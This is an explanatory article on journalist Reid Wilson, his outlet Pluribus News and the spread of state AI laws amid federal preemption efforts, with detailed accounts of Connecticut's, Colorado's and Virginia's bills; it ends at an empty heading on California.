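# Reid Wilson and Pluribus News on state AI laws and federal preemption

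## Reid Wilson, Pluribus News and the claim that states lead Congress

Reid Wilson is an American political journalist who founded Pluribus News, a news outlet on the 50 state legislatures, in October 2022. Most of its readers write state laws or are paid to try to influence them. Wilson built the outlet on the claim that policy starts in the state capitals, spreads from one to the next, and reaches Congress later. Artificial intelligence is a good test of that claim. States began passing AI laws while Congress had no general AI law, and since 2025 President Trump and Republicans in Congress have tried to stop the states from doing so.

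### From The Hotline to State Affairs

Wilson grew up in Seattle, where his mother was a journalist, and moved to Washington, D.C., to study at George Washington University. He has been a reporter since about 2005. His first job after college was assisting Chuck Todd at The Hotline, National Journal's digest of political news, and he later ran The Hotline himself. The Washington Post then hired him to write its first blog on state politics, around 2013 by his own rough estimate. He also wrote for The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. Most of this comes from *An Unblinking Focus on State News*, an August 2023 podcast from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), in which NCSL's head, Tim Storey, interviewed him.

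The collapse of the statehouse press corps drew Wilson to the states as a business. On a reporting trip to Sacramento for the Post, he found a press room where every seat carried a news outlet's placard. A friend from The Los Angeles Times told him to sit anywhere, because about 70% of those outlets had closed or no longer sent anyone. Wilson told Peck this story for *Pluribus News Shines a Spotlight on All 50 Statehouses*, a December 2022 profile in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher. He added that the decline was terrible for democracy but left experienced freelancers for him to hire.

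Pluribus News began publishing on October 3, 2022, with four reporters and two editors, Wilson among them. He was the sole owner, through a company called CPR Media. Pluribus later joined State Affairs, a New York startup that sells subscriptions to statehouse news and has bought older local titles. *Howey Politics sold to digital news startup State Affairs*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, covers one such purchase in Indiana. The date of the Pluribus deal is unclear. State Affairs told readers in an undated notice that Pluribus was now part of the company, and no dated announcement has turned up. On his podcast in June 2025, Todd introduced Wilson as the man who runs Pluribus and didn't mention a new owner, but that doesn't show the deal came later. State Affairs now lists Wilson as "GM, Enterprise News" (general manager). Kyle Trygstad is the managing editor of Pluribus.

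### Who reads it, who pays and who covers AI

At the launch, Wilson put the potential audience in the tens of thousands. He gave Peck estimates of about 12,000 legislative staffers, 50,000 registered state lobbyists and 40,000 people in corporate and government affairs nationwide, in addition to the 7,386 state legislators. Pluribus planned to make money from advertising, paid subscriptions and events. PublishPress' *Pluribus News is a WordPress-Powered Journalism Start-up* noted that this set it apart from States Newsroom, a nonprofit network of statehouse sites.

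Pluribus News is free for legislators and their staff. By August 2023, more than 1,500 legislators were getting its morning newsletter, Pluribus AM, which summarises the outlet's own stories and those of other newsrooms. Everyone else pays for full access. State Affairs lists Pluribus's coverage of all 50 states at $145.83 a month, billed annually, in what looks like a draft price list.

Pluribus divided its reporting by policy area and at first had no separate AI beat. One area was "disruption", which Wilson explained to Peck in 2022 as cryptocurrency, the cannabis economy and banking. ChatGPT came out that November, and AI stories went into the same category. The reporter on the beat is Austin Jenkins, who had covered the Washington State legislature for public radio for nearly two decades and who also writes about infrastructure. *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025), an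 overview of the new year's AI bills that advocates of AI regulation circulated in January 2025, summarised his reporting. Wilson edits, speaks at conferences and gives interviews. No signed article by him on AI has been found, so his talks and interviews are the available sources for his views on it.

### The claim and its three premises

Wilson repeats his claim almost word for word. According to Pluribus News' *About Us*, a policy that starts in Sacramento, Austin or Albany spreads to 25 more states the next year and gets "to Congress the year after that". He gave Midwestern legislators a looser version in July 2023, according to CSG Midwest's *Policy breakthroughs are continuing in states amid a deep national partisan divide* (2023). He used Des Moines and Madison as the example capitals, and the last step was for a policy to "become federal policy in a few years".

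The two versions of the claim are different predictions. An idea can easily come "to Congress" because members introduce bills on nearly everything. A prediction that it will become federal policy is more meaningful, but "a few years" is not a specific date. Both versions assume that Congress is gridlocked, that state legislators copy each other across state lines, and that federal law follows.

Wilson cites lobbying spending as evidence of gridlock in Congress. He told Storey that lobbyists spent about $3.5 billion on the federal government in a year and about $2.2 billion in the 27 states with comparable disclosure rules. Allowing for the other 23, he concluded that interest groups spend roughly as much on the states as on Washington. His estimate for the states is an extrapolation, but others describe the same contrast between Congress and the states on AI. Michigan Public's *These major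 issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) found the parties cooperating on AI and data centers in state capitals while partisanship stalled Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Congress was still stuck on AI regulation as states went ahead.

Congress can still pass some major laws, though. In August 2025 West Virginia's House speaker, Roger Hanshaw, complained to Pluribus News that "Congress can't legislate anymore". The newsletter that quoted him, *What we learned at NCSL* (2025), also described lawmakers struggling with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress had passed the month before and which made the biggest change to federal Medicaid policy in decades. Republicans had used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In its second-anniversary statement in 2024, Pluribus News had expected the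 coming election to leave Washington divided. Republicans instead won the presidency and both chambers, which allows a party to move fast on anything it can fit into a budget bill.

Wilson knows the premise about copying best. In that same statement, Pluribus News called state legislatures "interrelated organisms" and argued that other outlets pay too much attention to model bills, the ready-made drafts that interest groups give to friendly legislators. Legislators also find ideas in each other's work. Wilson's favourite example in 2023 was California's design code for children, a law on how online services must treat young users. He told Storey that versions had gone to Minnesota, New York, Utah, Arkansas and, he thought, Connecticut, which is five states, far fewer than 25. School vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling, are a better example, because by his account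 about two dozen states followed Iowa.

But states can produce similar bills from a common source without copying each other. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that several state efforts on AI appeared to draw on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model legislation. One of Wilson's own examples also suggests a common source, in this case Fox News. He told Peck that bills on transgender rights and critical race theory were in 20 to 30 states within a week of the issues appearing on the channel.

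Pluribus is also part of the process it describes. Wilson told Storey that he hoped legislators would find their "next big idea" in its coverage, which is partly why he gives it to them free. If the outlet succeeds, there will be more copying for it to report, partly because of its own coverage.

For the last step, from the states to federal law, Wilson offered Peck three cases:

- Four Republican governors in the Midwest worked on welfare reform in the 1990s, and President Clinton made it his signature domestic achievement.
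- Mitt Romney's health plan in Massachusetts became the basis of the Affordable Care Act under President Obama.
- The Koch brothers and George Soros backed criminal justice reform in states such as Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas before President Trump signed a federal version.

These are big laws, and they did grow out of state policy. But Wilson picked them after the fact. Anyone who works backwards from a famous federal law will usually find a state that tried something similar first. Measuring how often state policy becomes federal law requires starting from the state laws and counting those that Congress never took up, and Wilson has not published such a count. His cases also took much longer than "the year after that". Massachusetts passed its health law in 2006 and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Texas began its prison reforms in 2007 and the federal law came in 2018.

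The premises are also in tension, because the more gridlocked Congress is, the less likely it is to turn a state idea into federal law two years later. Speaking about the design codes, Wilson told Storey that the states were creating a "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state laws that a national company must obey all at once, and that Congress would eventually have to deal with it. Congress could do that by adopting the states' idea or by overriding their laws.

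### Preemption and the path of a state bill

Preemption is the legal term for federal law overriding state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave states no room to regulate. Congress often sets a minimum standard instead, which states may exceed.

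A president has much less power here. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) argued in December that the Trump administration certainly could not block state AI laws through an executive order alone. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, agreed six months later that preempting them would take a bipartisan compromise. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

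States preempt their own cities in the same way, sometimes at the cities' request. A Colorado legislator told Wilson that mountain-town councils were calling to ask for a state law that would override them on housing. Council members could then blame the state government for new apartments their voters did not want.

Wilson's claim about the states also needs some care, because something can be "happening" in 25 states when legislators have only filed bills. After a legislator introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to a committee, which may hold a hearing, amend it, vote on it or let it die. Many bills get no further. Bills that clear committee go to a vote of the full chamber and then through the same steps in the second chamber, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the two chambers pass different texts, they have to agree on one version. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill,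 or in most states can let it become law unsigned. Legislators can override a veto, in most states with a two-thirds vote. Many laws then wait months or longer before they take effect, and opponents use the time to seek amendments or a delay. After that, a state agency or the attorney general has to enforce them.

### What Wilson has said about AI

Before NCSL's summit in Indianapolis in August 2023, Wilson opened his calendar to every state legislator in the country. About 35 booked a slot, Democrats and Republicans in roughly equal numbers, with more from minority parties than from majorities. The group was self-selected, and he used the meetings to collect story ideas. At earlier summits he had mostly heard legislators talk about catching up with other states, for instance on electric school buses. This time they were looking at problems nobody had tackled yet, including AI.

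Wilson told Storey that ChatGPT had started as a novelty, and that a few legislators had sought headlines by introducing bills it had written. The mood had since become more serious, which he summed up as "oh my god AI is coming". Legislators wanted to know what AI was, how government could use it, and whether to regulate it or speed it up to give the United States an advantage. He expected them all to reach different answers. Yet when Storey asked for the main points of the 2023 sessions, Wilson named social media, federal money and the workforce, but not AI.

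That October, Pluribus News held an online event, *AI's future is now*, with four legislators working on AI bills. One was Sen. James Maroney of Connecticut, who leads the working group where state lawmakers compare their drafts.

Wilson's longest discussion of AI was in June 2025 on Todd's podcast, transcribed as Metacast's *Zohran Mamdani's Win Is A Political Earthquake* (2025). He expected Congress to drop its proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He called rules against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets housing or medical care) "the low hanging fruit" for both parties. Todd doubted that states could hire people who understood the code. Wilson replied that they would not need to, because an insurance examiner can judge whether a company wrongly refused to cover a patient's treatment, whatever software the company used. He also thought that,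 with protections against discrimination in place, AI could speed up routine government work such as renewing driver's licenses at a time when many state employees are retiring.

Later reporting undercut the remark about low-hanging fruit. Six weeks after it, Pluribus News reported that lawmakers were losing enthusiasm for Colorado's broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which they had been keen to copy a year earlier, and that Maroney expected bills for particular sectors instead. Fortune found that by June 2026 state lawmakers had stepped back from broader efforts, including ones to hold AI developers accountable for bias.

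His proviso about discrimination seems to be the closest he has come to a personal position on AI. Wilson does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI is dangerous, or how strictly governments should regulate it. He gave Peck a commercial reason for staying out of such arguments. His readers have an R or a D after their names, and if he makes a liberal or conservative argument, he said, "I'm shutting off half my audience". He does sometimes take a side, as when he said on Todd's podcast that he was generally against public money for sports stadiums.

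### Selling lawmakers' attention

State Affairs sells advertisers access to the same readers. It offers to put messages from advocacy groups and companies before state lawmakers "in the moments they're seeking understanding", and lists Pluribus News first among the publications that carry them. It claims more than 250,000 subscribers, including over 7,000 legislators, and offers newsletter advertising, events and "branded content" (articles that an advertiser pays for). Its named clients include the drug industry's trade group PhRMA, Walmart, Duke Energy and Alibaba, which develops AI models. A legislator can therefore read a free story about an AI bill next to a message from a company that the bill would regulate.

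Washington's policy newsletters make money the same way. Technology companies are thought to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising against regulation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and that money helps sustain Politico, Axios, Punchbowl and others.

State Affairs says in its defence that it makes no endorsements, runs no opinion section and sources every story directly from legislators, staff, lobbyists and others involved. The policy on opinion may be newer than Pluribus, which invited outsiders to submit op-eds before the sale. These rules don't address the more likely risk that editors will go easy on an advertiser or choose not to pursue a story. There is no sign that this has happened with AI, and Wilson has been blunt about the companies most likely to buy such advertising. He told Todd that OpenAI, Meta and Google were spending heavily to lobby state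 legislatures, mostly against AI bills. He said they worked through liberal-sounding groups in California and conservative-sounding ones in Texas, with the money coming "from the same pot".

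## Counting AI bills and following the lawmakers who share them

Before the 2024 sessions opened, Pluribus News' *Hundreds of AI bills introduced in states* cited a count of 170 AI bills in 18 states from MultiState, a government affairs firm that tracks legislation for its clients. Early in 2024, Pluribus News' *6 AI bills to watch* cited NCSL's count of nearly 250 bills in 42 states. The difference between these counts doesn't measure growth, because they come from different trackers and the first covered only bills that legislators had filed early or carried over from 2023. Two weeks into the 2025 sessions, Austin Jenkins reported more than 300 bills in 36 states in *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025*.

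A single tracker is a better guide to the trend. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, when legislators in every state introduced at least one. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, put that year's total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states as most legislatures finished their work.

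New laws have not kept pace with new bills. A technology policy center at New York University counted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. Its director published the figures in July in Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Published counts of state AI bills introduced in 2025 range from 210 to 1,208. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded mostly by the private sector, reports the low figure in *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). It counted only bills that could affect how companies build or use AI. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found 260 measures, two-thirds of them from Democrats. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which defends state regulation, counted the most enacted bills.

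| Tracker | Introduced | Enacted | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | Bills affecting private companies' AI; nine of the 20 still awaited a governor's decision |
| Brookings | 260 | 22 | Measures related to AI, with others still pending |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 or 145 | Almost anything touching AI |
| Brennen | not given | 159 | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately |
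| Consumer Federation of America | more than 1,000 | 219 | AI bills signed by September |

Most of the gap comes from the definition of an AI bill. MultiState includes bills that set up a study committee, fund AI education, or deal with self-driving cars or facial recognition. Health care shows how much the definition matters. Akin (2025) reported in an October Pluribus News article, *Push to regulate AI in health care gains steam in states*, more than 250 bills on AI in health care alone, more than the Future of Privacy Forum found on all subjects. The forum put under 9% of its bills, or roughly 20, in the health category.

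Legislative calendars add some double counting. In 2026, 44 states entered the second year of a two-year session. Unfinished bills from 2025 carried over in 23 of them, while in the other 21 the bills died and sponsors had to file them again. Either way, the same proposal can count in both years' totals. New York and several other states also use companion bills, where each chamber files its own version of one proposal. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the firm counts each New York pair as two bills at introduction but one at passage, which makes the state's success rate look lower than it is.

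About 12% of the 2025 AI bills MultiState counted became law. That rate is ordinary, since the firm estimates that fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject pass. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorted the 144 new laws by what they require. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Another 22 placed duties only on government agencies, and 27 contained no mandates. Only 28 placed specific mandates on private developers (the companies that build AI systems) or deployers (those that use them on people), and most of those were narrow.

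### Two readings of a thousand bills

Opponents of state regulation usually cite the number of bills introduced. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did so in *Who Regulates AI?*, warning that a patchwork of state laws could split the national market and burden startups. Its guest Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, called about 1,100 bills in one year "just insane". Later in the conversation he conceded that "the vast majority of those bills are narrow" and concern local matters that states may properly regulate. He objects mainly to the few that set rules for how developers build their models. He compared them to California redesigning the engine of every car, which would affect the whole country, whereas the state may properly set its own speed limits.

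The Consumer Federation points out that few of the same thousand bills pass, and that few of those regulate anything. It cites an estimate by Dean Ball, a technology official in Trump's White House, that only a few dozen were substantive. It also found that 62% of the bills signed in 2025 came from states Trump had won, which undercuts the idea that AI laws come mainly from liberal states. But a law that makes creating deepfake pornography a crime counts as much in that percentage as a safety law for the largest AI developers.

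The supporters are closer to the truth about the numbers, because a bill that dies in committee obliges nobody, and twenty-eight laws in a year is far fewer than a thousand. Still, a single law in a state as large as California can change what a company does everywhere, and laws accumulate from year to year. Neither side's count measures how often two laws conflict, which is the concern behind the complaint about a patchwork. A company can often satisfy two disclosure rules by following the stricter one.

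The disagreement has continued past the 2026 sessions. On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that wants a national approach, released its review of the year's bills. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, summarised it as showing a trend toward fragmented requirements.

### From deepfakes to companion chatbots

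In early 2024 the bills Pluribus News described were mostly about deepfakes and the use of AI in government, classrooms and the private sector. By January 2025 Jenkins was also covering proposals to make AI companies liable for harm, modeled on product liability for cars. That summer, Pluribus News' *Lawmakers increasingly turn to AI for legislative work* (2025) reported that Massachusetts, New York and California were working on bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent mass-casualty disasters.

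Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, then became the main subject of state AI bills. Ahead of the 2026 sessions, Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* found more than a dozen chatbot bills. Soon bills in at least 29 states sought to restrict minors' access, and *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* called chatbots the year's top category of state AI legislation. By May 14, 2026, legislators had introduced at least 80 bills and six states had adopted new laws, according to that day's edition of Pluribus AM, *California poll shows Becerra narrowly ahead*.

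By July 1, Brennen had counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Eight of the laws came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Most build on two laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Typically, they require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* adds that New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours in long conversations.

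This is the best support so far in AI policy for Wilson's premise that states copy one another. Two states acted in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026, which is fewer than his 25 but the right order of magnitude and speed.

The copies do differ, with Republican-backed bills more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours federal preemption, had told Pluribus News to expect a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting chatbot rules, in comments the institute reposted as *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*. The differences over age checks come closest to supporting his prediction, but the bills conflict less than he expected because they share a core of disclosure and self-harm rules.

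Federal pressure may have helped make chatbots the leading subject of state AI bills. Trump's December 2025 executive order listed child safety among the subjects on which federal law should not preempt state law. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators, but grants that the subject would have drawn attention anyway. Some sponsors addressed both child safety and existential threats in one bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) describes frontier-model bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that also covered harm to children.

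All 50 states had AI bills in 2025, but far fewer had bills against AI personhood. Legal personhood lets a corporation own property or go to court in its own name. Lawmakers in four states filed bills that year to declare AI systems nonsentient, according to Pluribus News' *Indiana redistricting push on the ropes* (2025). In Ohio, Rep. Thad Claggett, the Republican chair of the House technology committee, proposed that no AI system could become a legal person. The story led that morning's Pluribus AM.

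### The working group

Chatbot laws spread without any obvious central organiser, but Maroney and his colleagues tried to organise in advance how states would copy broader AI laws. Members of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group dated their cooperation to 2022 in an open letter published in late 2024 by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the fall of 2023, dozens of lawmakers from more than half the states met to learn about AI, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maroney, the group's co-founder. They wanted common definitions above all. If two states define "developer" or "high-risk AI system" (one that plays a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing) the same way, a company can classify its products once for both.

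The Future of Privacy Forum administered the group, which had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states by October 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Any state legislator, state official or current staff member could join. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were only for lawmakers and staff. Maroney chaired an 11-member steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency.

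Members compared draft bills as well as definitions. The open letter promised draft model bills by early January 2025, with online sessions for comments, and said that no member was endorsing another's bill. NewDEAL Leaders' *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium* reported hopes that more than a dozen states would pass bills following the group's approach. When Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican on the steering committee, released his draft, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* called it a likely preview of bills in a dozen states.

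MultiState counted about a dozen bills in 2025 that would have put broad duties on deployers, and no state enacted any of the ones aimed at algorithmic discrimination. Virginia came closest, but Gov. Glenn Youngkin vetoed its bill. Sharing a draft evidently made it easier for lawmakers to introduce a bill but did little to win governors' support.

By then the group had also lost its coordinator, the Future of Privacy Forum. Critics had attacked the forum on social media and in an op-ed. Judging by the reply from its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, they accused it of importing European-style regulation, being partisan, running the group on government grants and having a hand in the Texas bill. Polonetsky denied all of it. He wrote that more than 90% of the forum's funding was private and that its federal grants paid for other work. He also said that lawmakers set the group's agenda and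 that Capriglione had worked on his bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The forum still withdrew in February 2025, saying that it did not want misperceptions about the group to affect its wider work.

The group's members argued that Congress would probably not act, and that states acting together could avoid the patchwork of laws industry complained about. This addresses objections to inconsistent rules but not objections to the rules themselves, since a strict law is no less burdensome when 20 states adopt it. Frazier's constitutional objection would, if anything, get stronger. He argues that state legislators overstep when they set out to protect the whole country in place of Congress, and a shared model bill looks more like that than one state's law does.

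The group continued without its coordinator. In May 2025 members were drafting a letter against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). That fall the State AI Policy Forum, hosted by Princeton University's technology policy center, took over convening it. Pluribus News' *Dems threaten to leave NGA over Guard deployments* (2025) described the forum as a continuation of Maroney's group and blamed the earlier withdrawal on pressure from right-leaning opponents of regulation.

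Some Democrats also talk with each other on the messaging app Signal. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that they use it to check whether lobbyists are telling every state the same story. Vermont Rep. Monique Priestley said the chat made her less intimidated about taking on heavily lobbied bills, because often only one or two people in a statehouse are leading on the issue.

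### Maroney's bill in Connecticut

Maroney had as much trouble in Connecticut as his colleagues had in other states. His 2024 bill would have required AI developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The state Senate passed it that April over the objections of Gov. Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat and former business executive. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that House Speaker Matt Ritter complained of being "stuck between him and the governor". Lamont wanted the states to act together. "You shouldn't have one state doing it," he said, according to Fortune (2024). Maroney could not promise that the other states in his working group would act too.

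The bill died in May after Lamont said he would veto it, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. That same night, the Colorado House advanced a similar bill, which became law. Maroney's idea therefore spread to another state before his own adopted it, which Wilson's claim doesn't allow for.

Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* describes how, in 2025, Maroney gave up the bill's central provisions in stages. The original text required companies to assess their systems' effects and take other steps against discrimination. On the morning of the Senate vote, Maroney proposed instead to protect companies from punitive damages if they followed recognised standards. By that night he had removed both sections, leaving mainly a duty to tell consumers when AI was being used to make an important decision about them. He told Pluribus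 News he was disappointed that he had not done "the work necessary to build a bigger coalition".

The Senate passed what was left of the bill, and Lamont, still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", threatened another veto. The House never voted on it. Connecticut did outlaw deepfake revenge pornography and fund AI education that year (CT Mirror, 2025). Maroney also got some housing protections into an update of the state's privacy law.

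The third attempt succeeded because the bill was different and the governor had a stake in it. Senate Bill 5 took in parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, CT Mirror reported, including a regulatory sandbox in which companies can test products with less risk of enforcement. The House passed it 131-17 on May 1, 2026. Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill* set out the main provisions:

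- Employers must tell workers and applicants when AI is a substantial factor in a decision about them.
- Companion chatbots must remind users that they are not human and refer people in distress to crisis services.
- Employees of frontier-model developers who report catastrophic risks get protection from discipline.
- Companies making mass layoffs must disclose whether AI is a reason.

At the request of Lamont's office, Maroney had dropped a requirement that employers explain decisions that went against a worker. CCIA still called the bill too broad. NetChoice, another technology trade group, urged the state to wait for a federal framework. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates the enactment to May 27, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* gives effective dates from October 2026 to January 2028.

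The Pluribus News headline used the word "sweeping", which fits the range of subjects better than the weight of the duties. Maroney had started with general rules against discrimination in housing, health care and lending, but those were gone. Much of the rest had precedents elsewhere. Utah already had a sandbox, and Brennen traces the whistleblower protection to the frontier laws in California and New York. Connecticut, which had supplied a model to Colorado in 2024, was borrowing from other states two years later.

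### An interview with both parties

In October 2025, Future Caucus, a nonprofit for millennial and Generation Z legislators, formed a 12-member task force on state AI policy. Jenkins (2025) interviewed its co-chairs, Priestley and Utah Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, in Pluribus News' *Q&A*. Both co-chairs have worked in technology. The edited interview includes answers from each to nearly every question.

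Jenkins asked why anyone needed another group when Maroney's and an NCSL task force already existed. Priestley hoped to connect the existing groups, and Fiefia called the new one complementary. Jenkins then asked how party affiliation shaped their views on federal preemption. Priestley said Congress was gridlocked and heavily lobbied. Fiefia acknowledged the worry about a patchwork of state laws and said the remedy was for states to share good practice. Although the interview included members of both parties, neither Priestley nor Fiefia defended preemption.

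In an exchange about the parties' different approaches, Jenkins contrasted the "lighter touch, pro-innovation approach" of Texas and Utah with Democratic states that place obligations on developers and deployers. Supporters of light regulation would choose that first label themselves. Fiefia said that Utah prefers to regulate deployers and that he tells fellow Republicans "guardrails are different from roadblocks". Priestley rejected the contrast, saying she often focuses on developers because she wants smaller companies to be able to innovate. She blamed lobbying and messaging for setting the parties against each other.

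The published version has no follow-up asking her which lobbyists or what messages, although Jenkins knew the subject well. Two weeks earlier, Jenkins (2025) had reported in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* on three new industry super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Meta funded two of them, and their spending through the 2026 elections could top $100 million. Jenkins did press the co-chairs on what the task force would produce and when. Future Caucus had announced a bipartisan policy memo, but on specific recommendations Fiefia would say only "Maybe, maybe not."

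## Colorado, California and Texas as three kinds of AI law

Colorado adopted a version of Maroney's bill in May 2024 and became the first state to regulate AI across many kinds of important decisions. California's main law, from 2025, covers the companies that build frontier models. Texas's law, passed the same year, mostly bans particular uses of AI. Supporters offered each law as a model for other states, but so far only California's has clearly become one.

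### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A company was presumed to have met this duty if it completed a set list of tasks. A developer's list included giving deployers the information they needed to assess a system's effects, and reporting discrimination risks to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. A deployer's list was longer and required it to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment, review each system every year, and tell people when the system played a substantial part in a decision about them. The deployer also had to let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human, if that was technically feasible. The act also required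 any business that put a chatbot in front of consumers to disclose that the chatbot was AI.

Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* called the act the most sweeping of its kind in the country and a possible framework for other states. It also covered at length the doubts of Gov. Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, who signed "with reservations" and asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" and wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork. The Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that parts of the act ignored the different roles of companies that build AI and companies that use it. Workday, which sells human resources software, welcomed the act as a step toward a common approach. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, replied that AI was developing faster than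 legislators could write policy on it, and that the law would change as the technology did.

Changing the law took two years. An attempt failed in the 2025 regular session, and Polis added the issue to the agenda of an August special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Democrats, the tech industry, consumer groups and unions negotiated for five days, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that they seemed to have a deal on Sunday night, but that it had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez then cut his bill down to a delay of the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

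The delay passed 48-14 in the House and 29-3 in the Senate, and nearly all the opponents were Democrats who wanted the law to start on time. Rep. Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the bill, took her name off it and said of the big tech companies, "They don't want to be responsible." In the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025), the chamber's head thanked Rodriguez for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process."

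### What Colorado kept in 2026

On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act while a lawsuit against it went ahead, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). By then a task force Polis had convened had spent months on a replacement. The legislature passed it in May as Senate Bill 26-189, and Polis signed it on May 14. He called the new law "a model for the rest of the country", MLex (2026) reported.

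The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews. It instead regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a job, home, loan, insurance policy, school place, medical service or public benefit. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it shouldn't be used. Deployers must give notice that they use such a system, which they can do with a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

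Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Almost none of this is in force yet. The new duties apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and only some provisions, mainly on rule-making, took effect immediately. The repeal of the 2024 act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties began on June 30, 2026, and last until the end of the year. But in May Polis said the old law hadn't taken effect, and the privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), understood the bill as a further delay. Because there was also a court order, Colorado employers and lenders appear to have had no new duties in practice this year.

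The sponsors defended the rewrite as a balance. People denied a home or a job "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Disclosing the criteria protects rejected applicants individually, but the 2024 act would have made companies look for patterns of discrimination, which an individual applicant can't see.

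### Virginia's attempt to follow

In March 2025, Gov. Youngkin vetoed a Virginia bill that was a narrower version of Colorado's original act. Del. Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, had gotten it through the legislature in 60 days, on party lines. Youngkin said it would cost the state jobs and investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned that it would harm small businesses, and the head of another industry-backed group predicted that Virginia would go "from an AI hub into a ghost town". Consumer Reports didn't regret the veto, because it thought the bill's exemptions would let many companies evade it. Maldonado answered that legislators had already seen with social media what happens when they fall behind, and promised to try again.

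Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) treated the veto as a turning point. The outlet had thought AI might follow consumer data privacy, where 19 states had passed laws, most of them based on a framework Virginia adopted in 2021. That is a much better example of states copying each other than anything Wilson cited from 2023. After the veto, Pluribus suggested that Republican and Democratic states might go "more drastically separate ways". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed that a shift was under way and blamed short sessions and budget crises for the lack of new laws. Pluribus was closer to right about the backlash, since Colorado has since given up most of its model. But the chatbot laws of 2026 show that the split between parties was less drastic than Pluribus expected.

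### California's second attempt

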